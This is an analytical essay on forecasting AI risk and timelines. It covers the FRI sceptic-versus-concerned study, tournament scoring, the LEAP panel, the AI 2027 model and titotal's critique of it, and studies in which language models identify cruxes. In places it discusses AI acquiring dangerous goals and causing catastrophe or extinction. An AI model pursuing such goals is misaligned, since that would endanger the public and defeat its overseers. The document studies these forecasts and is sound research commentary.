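Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime, in a world that usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent, since many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

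Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. "Whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory," Blake said in one call. Three sceptics said their biggest disagreement with the other side was about the long chain of things that must go wrong.

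Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics list the events needed for extinction, multiply their probabilities and get a low number, while Teshi and others do the same for the events needed for *survival* and also get a low number. On this account, both sides use the same kind of chain and are equally exposed to the multiple-stage fallacy, but they treat different outcomes as the default. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that one side generally prefers theory.

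Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made similar objections. One argued that the concerned group's trust in multi-step arguments shouldn't be called a difference in worldview until someone checks whether the group reasons this way about other subjects. If they do it only for AI, it could be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to supply a theory, whereas a sceptic can just point out that nothing like it has ever happened. A third reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, since long arguments about how the future will go are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. FRI's own list of open questions includes whether the difference would appear in other debates.

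### What kind of disagreement was left

The published medians allow a rough version of the log calculation used earlier on Carlsmith's premises. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI first, dividing each group's final estimate by its probability of powerful AI gives the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI, which is 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. The gap between the groups' final estimates therefore comes almost entirely from what they expect to happen after powerful AI exists: how soon AI far exceeds people, whether it acquires dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society responds. Rosenberg and colleagues drew these four drivers from participants' forecasts and written reasons, but did not calculate how much each one contributes.

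Some of the numbers were clearly guesses. One participant called their forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate". Another estimate changed so much with fifty more minutes' thought that it must have had little support. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing people in two separate incidents, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. After an hour's work, the median was 17%, below where they had started, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

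Guessing alone doesn't explain the main gap. People who know they are guessing should find an opponent's number fairly plausible and move a long way towards it. About half the participants did move in the other side's direction, but after eight weeks the two groups had converged very little. The disagreement over whether capable AI leads to dangerous goals looks more like a substantive one. Each side had a mechanism in mind and could defend it, and evidence about how AI systems behave would be relevant to the dispute.

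Starting points probably account for much of the remaining disagreement. To raise a forecaster from 0.12% to 20%, an observation would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Conversation rarely provides evidence that strong. Two people who start this far apart can agree on what each new piece of evidence implies and still remain 200 times apart in odds. However, participants defended their starting points by citing different precedents, so some evidence could move them, and the history of extinctions did move one person.

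Rosenberg and colleagues allow that the beliefs may rest partly on social incentives, personality or intuitions that people find hard to put into words. They cannot tell whether this is so, and their sample would make it difficult to find out. It had only 22 people, whom FRI had selected because they disagreed and seemed likely to cooperate. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts, so nobody can separate the effect of training from the effect of views on AI. The concerned group was also more worried than most specialists, judging by the tournament, where the median AI expert gave extinction a 3% chance.

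The crux results deserve particular caution because there were so few forecasters that chance could account for the order of many of the questions. Participants' predictions of how their own views would change were also not very reliable. Concerned participants had mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but some later lowered them substantially because policymakers were paying attention. If such predictions were wrong, the expected narrowing of 5% could be much too large or too small.

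### Scoring the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the IMO.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
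|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On each of the four outcomes, the experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. Advances in language models drove all four, so the outcomes weren't independent, and multiplying the ratios to get 65 to 1 would overstate the case for the experts. The fair figure is much closer to the ratio for a single outcome.

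The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their greater accuracy about AI may reflect a general expectation of rapid progress as much as any special insight.

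Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on these near-term questions and their estimates of the various dangers by 2100, and none were statistically significant. A reader therefore can't use the accuracy scores to decide whose estimate of extinction to believe.

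This doesn't rule out a connection for AI in particular. The scores combine AI benchmarks with questions about bioweapons and hydrogen, and participants' abilities varied too little for a correlation to be easy to detect. On the AI questions alone, the group that thought AI more dangerous did better. But those questions tested expectations about the speed of progress, while the 2023 groups differed mainly over what powerful AI would do. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

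### The expert panel

FRI now questions a larger group repeatedly through a panel known as LEAP, which is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the members as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts. FRI also puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public. In the first results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed.

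An early question in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) LEAP shows how a survey can misreport what people believe. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists what share of judges would later choose each description as the best match. FRI's report treated the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected only 60% of judges to agree, would answer 60%, and the report would treat that as a 60% chance of moderate progress. According to *Introducing LEAP* and the discussion beneath it, FRI corrected the report after readers raised the problem.

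The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* returns to the risk of catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before deaths reached that level. The sceptics of 2023 had also expected people to react in time, so whether they would is still in dispute.

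In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported new forecasts of when AI will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Under that assumption, superforecasters no longer expect it later than experts do, at least on this definition, but the dates don't reflect anyone's doubts about whether it will come at all. The same round also repeated a summer 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040, the panel's first repeat. Such repeats should eventually show whether the groups are converging.

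The panel gave those dates before OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Someone who expected what those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

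Most forecasters expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize calibre was about 2054. Todd, a member of the panel, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. However, forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

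Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and others from the same period look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%. Todd's own forecast as a panelist was 32% for a year later, which was higher than most of the panel's. The survey's respondents were also close on several other benchmarks, though they underestimated progress on a set of hacking challenges by 20 points.

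Faster AI progress than expected may do little to reconcile the two sides of the 2023 study. Participants estimated the chance that AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, which the sceptics put at 20% and the concerned group at 10%. If AI did so, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 23.75% to 20%.

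## The AI 2027 forecast and its critics

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, along with research supplements, numerical estimates with ranges, and the code for one of their models. Readers who disagreed could therefore look for the exact numbers they disputed. One critic did so at length, and the exchange that followed is a good test of whether publishing the reasoning behind a forecast helps people find the source of a disagreement.

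### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. After finishing one ending, they added a more hopeful one starting from roughly the same premises.

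Five supplements cover the date AI takes over coding, the speed of progress after that, the growth of computing power, the goals AIs would develop, and security. The authors flagged some of their assumptions clearly. They called their task impossible and compared it to predicting how a world war in 2027 would go. In the first footnote, they wrote that the scenario shows roughly their most likely date and that their median dates are somewhat later. One of them quotes this footnote in the discussion of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

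The supplement on dates received the most criticism. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". With such a system, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption to supply chains. Most inputs come with an 80% range and a sentence or two of reasoning. Some of the reasoning is frank, as when Jurkovic calls one estimate "mostly an intuitive guess". But Lifland and Jurkovic did not add a general notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" until December 2025, eight months after publication.

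### Extending the trend in time horizons

The simpler of the supplement's two models starts from METR's time-horizon measurements. In early 2025, the best public AI completed 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic each choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need and estimate how long AI will take to reach it. They then add about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one month because companies have better models than the public does. A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing each input from a range of values.

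Lifland's target horizon is ten years of work and Jurkovic's is six weeks. Much of this 80-fold difference comes from how each adjusts for METR's tasks being tidier than real work. Lifland thinks a horizon of about six months on real work would be enough, but that an AI would need a ten-year horizon on tasks like METR's to reach it.

The horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019 and every three and a half months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settle on 4.5 months for the next doubling, and then consider three possibilities. Every later doubling could take just as long, each could take 10% less time than the one before, or each could take 10% more. If the first doubling takes T months and each one after it takes 10% less, then n doublings take

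T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

Because each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 10T, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 15 minutes to each forecaster's target, using that forecaster's central estimates and ignoring any help that AI gives to research.

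| Later doublings take | Lifland's probability | Jurkovic's probability | Months to ten work-years | Months to six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time each | 45% | 40% | 37 | 29 |
| The same time | 45% | 50% | 73 | 45 |
| 10% more time each | 10% | 10% | 168 | 71 |

The choice of target changes the forecast by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by eight months if it shortens. People arguing about the target could therefore waste a lot of time if they don't discuss the shape of the curve first.

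The starting point matters even less. If today's AI had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would need about 36 more doublings. These would take another 13 years at a constant pace, but on the faster curve they would delay Lifland's target by only eight months.

Finally, the model assumes that AI speeds up the research that improves AI. This speedup applies to all three shapes, so even the "exponential" option grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

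### Adding the gap between benchmarks and real work

Lifland gives more weight to a second model, which is meant to account for what benchmarks don't measure. It starts with the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to cross a series of gaps between those tasks and real work. The table gives each forecaster's median for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 rate. The FutureSearch column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters at that company.

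| What the AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | FutureSearch minus Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | −5.3 |
| Work in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 | +8.0 |
| Work from vague goals without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | +12.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Specialise in one company's work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | +0.7 |
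| Do all this cheaply and fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | +6.6 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | +9.2 |
| **Sum of medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** | **+32.1** |

With this model, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032. The published estimates show that the largest part of this difference comes from the gap for working without feedback. FutureSearch points out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times, so the agents may depend heavily on a scoring function that real projects lack. Lifland expects that an AI that can finish very long coding projects will already have learned to cope with poor feedback. This disagreement is substantive, and testing agents on long tasks without a scoring function would help to settle it.

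The allowance for anything the list has missed adds another nine months, and nobody can have much evidence for that number. The difference over large codebases may be partly a misunderstanding. The published milestone involves files totalling more than 500,000 lines, but FutureSearch's reasoning refers to "the 100k lines required", so its forecasters may have judged a different version. Similarly, the text describes the milestone for long tasks as tasks of about a month, but the range entered in the model, 8 to 1,000 hours, has a geometric midpoint of about 90 hours, or just over two working weeks.

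Someone can also accept every benchmark forecast but disagree about the size of the gaps. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, who argued publicly in 2025 that human-level AI was decades away. Erdil could expect the same scores as Lifland and still give a much later date, because he thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI.

### Errors that the critic found

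In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal worked through the code for the timelines models and published a detailed critique. The authors replied briefly at the time and at length in December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes.

The most important mistake concerned how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. In the model, the speed-up was 1.1 times in early 2025 and, with Lifland's numbers, 8.5 times when the coder arrives. At the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the *extra* speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1 back, which gives 1.87. The published ranges support this account. Lifland's 80% range for the final speed-up is 2.5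 to 40, and its geometric mean is close to the stated 8.5 only if you subtract 1 from both ends first and add it back afterwards.

titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards. For past years it gave speed-ups below 1, as if AI tools had once slowed researchers down. Fixing the bug moved the median date in the time horizon model nine months later. With the other corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The largest of the other changes, worth 13 months, was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.

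titotal also objected to a graph that the authors had shared widely, which showed a smooth curve passing through METR's data and on to 2027. Its caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%, and no run of the model had produced the curve. The authors agreed that they should have used a real run. They later found that the curve didn't follow the 15% rule either, because of a separate bug. They still think titotal overstates the harm. In the full *Response*, they note that the mistaken curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical run of the model, so comparing new AI systems with it made their forecast look worse than it should have.

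The table lists some of titotal's smaller points.

| titotal's point | The authors' answer | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Companies now release models sooner after training them, but this doesn't show that growth is accelerating | Agreed, and removed the argument | Error |
| The curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never enters the simulation | The forecasters adjusted its result by judgement; the text now explains this, and the successor model drops RE-Bench | Unclear writing |
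| The "exponential" option isn't exponential in time | Added a note that the label ignores AI's help with research | Definition |
| The highest possible RE-Bench score is a guess | Yes, but METR's estimates and human scores informed it | Guess |
| The ranges are still too narrow | True to some extent, and the overall forecasts are wider | Guess |
| The model has too many parts for so little data | Leaving out an important factor would mean adjusting for it by intuition anyway | Substantive |

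The AI 2027 authors reject titotal's charge that their write-up misrepresented the code. titotal also wrongly said at first that the write-up omitted a parameter, but later corrected the error.

### The dispute over accelerating growth

titotal's main objection was to the option in which doublings keep getting shorter. A curve that reaches infinity on almost the same date from any starting point looked like a poor basis for 40–45% of a forecast. The authors reply that the length of a doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling as well. Under that rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the starting point would matter enormously. This answers the objection about insensitivity, but it doesn't show that doublings really do get shorter.

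The authors offer two arguments that AI's time horizon will grow faster than exponentially. The first is that an AI better than people at every task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. If AI gets there with a finite amount of progress, growth must at some point outpace any exponential. The second is that later doublings should be easier because the skills they require carry over from one long task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking down problems and noticing mistakes.

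Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The authors measure a task by how long it takes a person, so an infinite horizon means only that an AI can do whatever people can do. Someone who takes a horizon to measure how hard a task is in itself will find an infinite one absurd, since there will always be harder tasks. The authors say they have seen people talk past one another because of this.

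Even if both sides accepted the human-based definition, they would still disagree about whether long tasks get easier for AI. titotal doubts that they do, because AI learns from examples and the world contains many more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. titotal also calculated that, late in the curve, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks of ordinary development, and the published parameters do give that figure. titotal asks what could cause such a jump, since five weeks is too short to bring much new data or computing power. The forecast's argument about skill implies that AI would have little left to learn by then.

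The central question is whether planning skill learned on tasks of one length carries over to much longer ones. Lifland expects the acceleration to become substantial somewhere between horizons of weeks and months, so measurements in that range would be informative, unlike the data available in 2025. The *Response* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 15 minutes, and GPT-5, with a horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from Claude's release gives a doubling time of about seven months. Counting from the forecasting model's publication in April gives a faster trend. The *Response* puts this doubling time at about four months, but it counts 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August instead of 4.2, so the figure should be about five. The two measurements are therefore compatible with either the old trend or a faster one, and the authors agree that the recent data are weak evidence. After the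 exchange, they became more confident in accelerating growth and wrote that they should have given it a probability above 45%.

### Where both sides were guessing

The 10% rate is much harder to defend than the claim that growth accelerates at all. The original write-up gave no reason for it and no range around it. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, and they matched about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story, that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The AI 2027 authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

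Lifland later tried to check the rate by estimating how hard doublings would be at different lengths, without looking at what the answers implied for the curve. The results suggested the curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. Lifland calls this weak evidence, but stronger than most of what is available. The authors' next model uses the same type of curve, with a central rate of 8% instead of 10%.

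Shortening each doubling by 8% instead of 10% matters, because infinitely many doublings then take 12.5 times as long as the first one instead of ten times. Still, titotal and Lifland would be making a mistake if they spent much time debating the two figures, because neither of them could produce evidence that favors one over the other. Publishing the code at least let readers try their own numbers. *The practical value of flawed models* reports setting the probability of accelerating growth to almost zero because it looked suspicious, but admits missing how strange the curve was, along with several other problems that titotal found. In his first answer to titotal, Lifland said that someone who ruled out built-in acceleration but accepted the rest of the model should still give a superhuman coder more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

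titotal and AI 2027's authors also disagree about how to use such an uncertain model. titotal argues that people shouldn't base life decisions on it and should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. AI 2027's authors reply that some decisions assume a timeline whether or not anyone writes one down. Someone who goes to law school, for example, is betting that a long legal career will still be possible afterward. They agree that plans should be robust, but think a robust plan has to work if powerful AI comes soon.

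### Did the model produce the belief?

Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the critique in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. A commenter in the discussion doubted that the curve fitting was "causally upstream" of what almost any of the authors believed. The commenter suggested that they had a complicated picture of the future in mind and used the model as a quick check that this picture wasn't absurd. If so, titotal had spent weeks refuting a model that the forecast didn't depend on.

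Kokotajlo consulted Lifland and tried to reconstruct what had happened. They had first set the scenario in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which came from arguments about training AI agents and from a very crude version of the gaps model. The published model and other new evidence then moved this median to 2028. By then, rewriting the story would have taken a lot of work without changing its implications. Of the other supplements, the computing forecasts went directly into the story, early work on AI goals determined the goals of its AIs, and the model of progress after automated coding was mostly a check. Kokotajlo concluded that the commenter was partly right but had undersold the research.

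Lifland added that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and that almost none of the scenario's reviewers had looked at the model. He said he had tried not to tune the inputs to fit his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent.

These accounts are honest, but psychologists have good reasons to doubt people's explanations of their own judgments. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all of them denied that position could have mattered. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other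 photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Hall and Johansson later got similar results with written moral opinions, where some people argued for the opposite of the answer they had just given.

Critics of this research reply that it relies on trivial choices or on tricks. Shoppers who looked at the stockings from left to right and gradually came to like them more could have been influenced by position and still have reported honestly and accurately what they noticed. People also seem to report their thinking more accurately when they describe it while solving a problem than when they explain it afterwards. *AI 2027* took months to produce and left drafts and code behind, so there was more than memory to go on. Even so, Kokotajlo offered the history only as well as he and Lifland could remember it.

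The best reply to the commenter is that a reason can support a belief even if it came later. Kokotajlo says the authors would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible. If so, the model was a real constraint on the scenario, but the check may have been too easy to pass. The model has so many adjustable inputs that the authors could probably have found reasonable-looking settings for any date within a decade, as titotal's six curves suggest.

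The authors' response to criticism is better evidence of whether the model influenced their forecast than their memory is. Lifland first wrote that titotal's points would not significantly move the authors' overall median, but he later edited his response to say that the resulting changes plausibly would. If the model had not influenced his forecast, correcting it should not have changed the forecast. A cleaner test would be for forecasters to write down, before anyone checks a model, how much they would change their forecasts if its answer changed by two years.

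### A model with adjustable forecasters

On 31 December 2025, the authors released a successor, the AI Futures Model, which combines the two earlier models and covers progress before and after the automation of coding. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power needed to train an equally capable AI with the methods of a reference year. This puts better methods and more chips in the same units. A forecaster chooses the time horizon that full automation of coding requires, can add a further gap to account for real work, and estimates the effective compute needed to get there.

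The model's website shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts side by side, with their settings, and visitors can enter their own. Someone who disagrees with both can copy one forecaster's settings and change them one at a time to see which ones affect the forecast. This works only for disagreements about numbers, so a reader who thinks time horizons have little to do with automating research can't express that by changing the settings.

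In their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called it a huge weakness of their own method that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They also said that people strongly disagree about accelerating growth, which leads to vastly different predictions. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. People who disagree about the shape of the time horizon curve can set it aside and check whether the other methods give a similar date.

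### What opposed authors agreed on

Late in 2025, several *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The two works had appeared in the same month and seemed to contradict each other. The statement shows that much of the contradiction disappears once both sides specify which AI they mean. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI would not behave like one if companies built and deployed it in the near future.

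They also agree that AI will probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks while still failing at some everyday tasks, so those scores are unlikely to be a crux. They accept that nobody has solved alignment, that governments should be able to track what AI companies are doing, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagree strongly about how likely strong AGI is in the next few years. In the notation used earlier, they largely agree on P(U|C), where C is the early arrival of strong AGI, but disagree on P(C). They don't have to resolve that disagreement before considering policies that make sense at both values of P(C), such as more transparency from companies.

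### Grading the first year

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with actual events. Across the measurable quantities, progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that AI assistants would be impressive in demonstrations but struggle to find regular users. By July, a preliminary estimate based on more data put the pace at about 75%.

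The average conceals large differences:

- **Coding benchmark:** the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025. The scenario had predicted 85%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached that value in June.
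- **Research speed-up:** AI's help with software research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025.

The overall grade depends partly on the averaging method. Averaging over categories gives 58–66%, while individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. It also depends on which curve is used for comparison. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical scenario-matching run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the mistaken graph shown to the public. A supporter could therefore call the forecast accurate, and a critic could call it much too fast, using the same measurements.

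In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved the February estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

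### Later dates, then earlier ones

At first, the authors' forecasts moved later. When they released the new model at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo said things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario and gave a new date of around 2030. Corrections to the modelling, including fixes to the bug and to the treatment of diminishing returns, also made the forecasts later.

News reports exaggerated the change. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years, from 2027 to the 2030s. Part of that delay came from comparing the authors' earlier *most likely* year, 2027, with their new medians. The median can be much later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. In Lifland's revised time horizon model of May 2025, for example, the most likely year was 2027 and the median was February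 2029. Kokotajlo said at the time that the authors' dates had already been later than 2027 when they published the scenario, and were now a bit later still.

In spring 2026, the forecast dates began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, over the first three months of new evidence, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. In August, new methods based on revenue and engineers' productivity made the forecast dates only slightly earlier, but made the forecasters somewhat more confident in them.

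The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to a 2027 forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now consider it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive that year, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

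This time, the change came mainly from METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario. In February, this quantity was among those behind schedule.

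METR said it would not be surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI's share of that is 80% on a log scale, which reproduces the 1.7, then AI alone speeds up progress by between 1.2 and 2.4 times. Someone who disputes the new date should therefore start with METR's estimate rather than the shape of the time horizon curve, because the estimate is what moved the authors back to 2027.

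## Using language models to find cruxes

titotal had to work through the code behind *AI 2027* to find out which of its assumptions mattered most. Few forecasts get such a patient critic. Language models read much faster than people do, and researchers already use them to sort arguments and draw causal maps. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether they can also pick out the questions on which a forecast depends. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, compared the cruxes that a model names with the points on which repeated forecasts actually differ. Dai and colleagues, who built the benchmark CruxBench, checked how far a prediction market moves when a model's proposed crux gets an answer.

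### Comparing repeated forecasts

A language model that forecasts the same event many times doesn't always give the same reasons. Reber and colleagues treat a crux as a sub-question that these forecasts answer differently and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They looked for cruxes in three ways. They asked a model to name the likely cruxes before it saw any forecast. They had a model read one finished forecast and list the premises it relied on. Finally, they had a model compare many forecasts in pairs and list the facts on which each pair disagreed, even if both predicted the same outcome.

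The models made about 30 forecasts for each of 15 events on Metaculus and nine for each of 59 games in the American college basketball tournament. They made every forecast before anyone knew the results. For Metaculus, the models searched the web separately for each forecast, so two forecasts of the same event could rest on different evidence. For basketball, a model wrote three scouting reports on every team in advance, and each of a game's nine forecasts used a different pairing of the two teams' reports.

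One Metaculus question was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. The cruxes named in advance were general, such as whether Frontier would keep enough cash. The cruxes drawn from the finished forecasts also covered cash, but included specific facts such as Frontier's score on a measure of bankruptcy risk and the restructuring of its rival Spirit Airlines.

To compare two lists in their main analysis, Reber and colleagues matched two cruxes if answering one would settle the other, even if they were worded differently. A small model scored each pair on this criterion, using an estimated 86 times less computing power than a language model acting as judge. The researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each list, grouped the matching ones, and calculated the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists.

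A crux that matches no other is in a group by itself, which can't include cruxes from both lists, so a low share of mixed groups might only mean that the cruxes are varied. To account for this, Reber and colleagues kept the groups the same but randomly shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes from each list, a group of two will contain both labels 51% of the time after shuffling, and a group of three 77% of the time. Averaging these probabilities over all the groups gives the share of mixed groups to expect if both lists came from a single pool.

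Cruxes named in advance overlapped with the observed ones much less than they did after shuffling. The overlap was 13.4% for basketball, compared with 39.2% after shuffling, and 39.9% for Metaculus, compared with 70.9%. It was below the shuffled figure in 55 of the 59 basketball games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus events.

The next table adds the cruxes found by reading one forecast. To keep the comparison fair, it excludes observed cruxes from any pair that includes that forecast, which slightly changes the figures for cruxes named in advance.

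| Source of the cruxes | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: shuffled | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | 14.6% | 41.4% | 35.1% | 56.9% |
| Read from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

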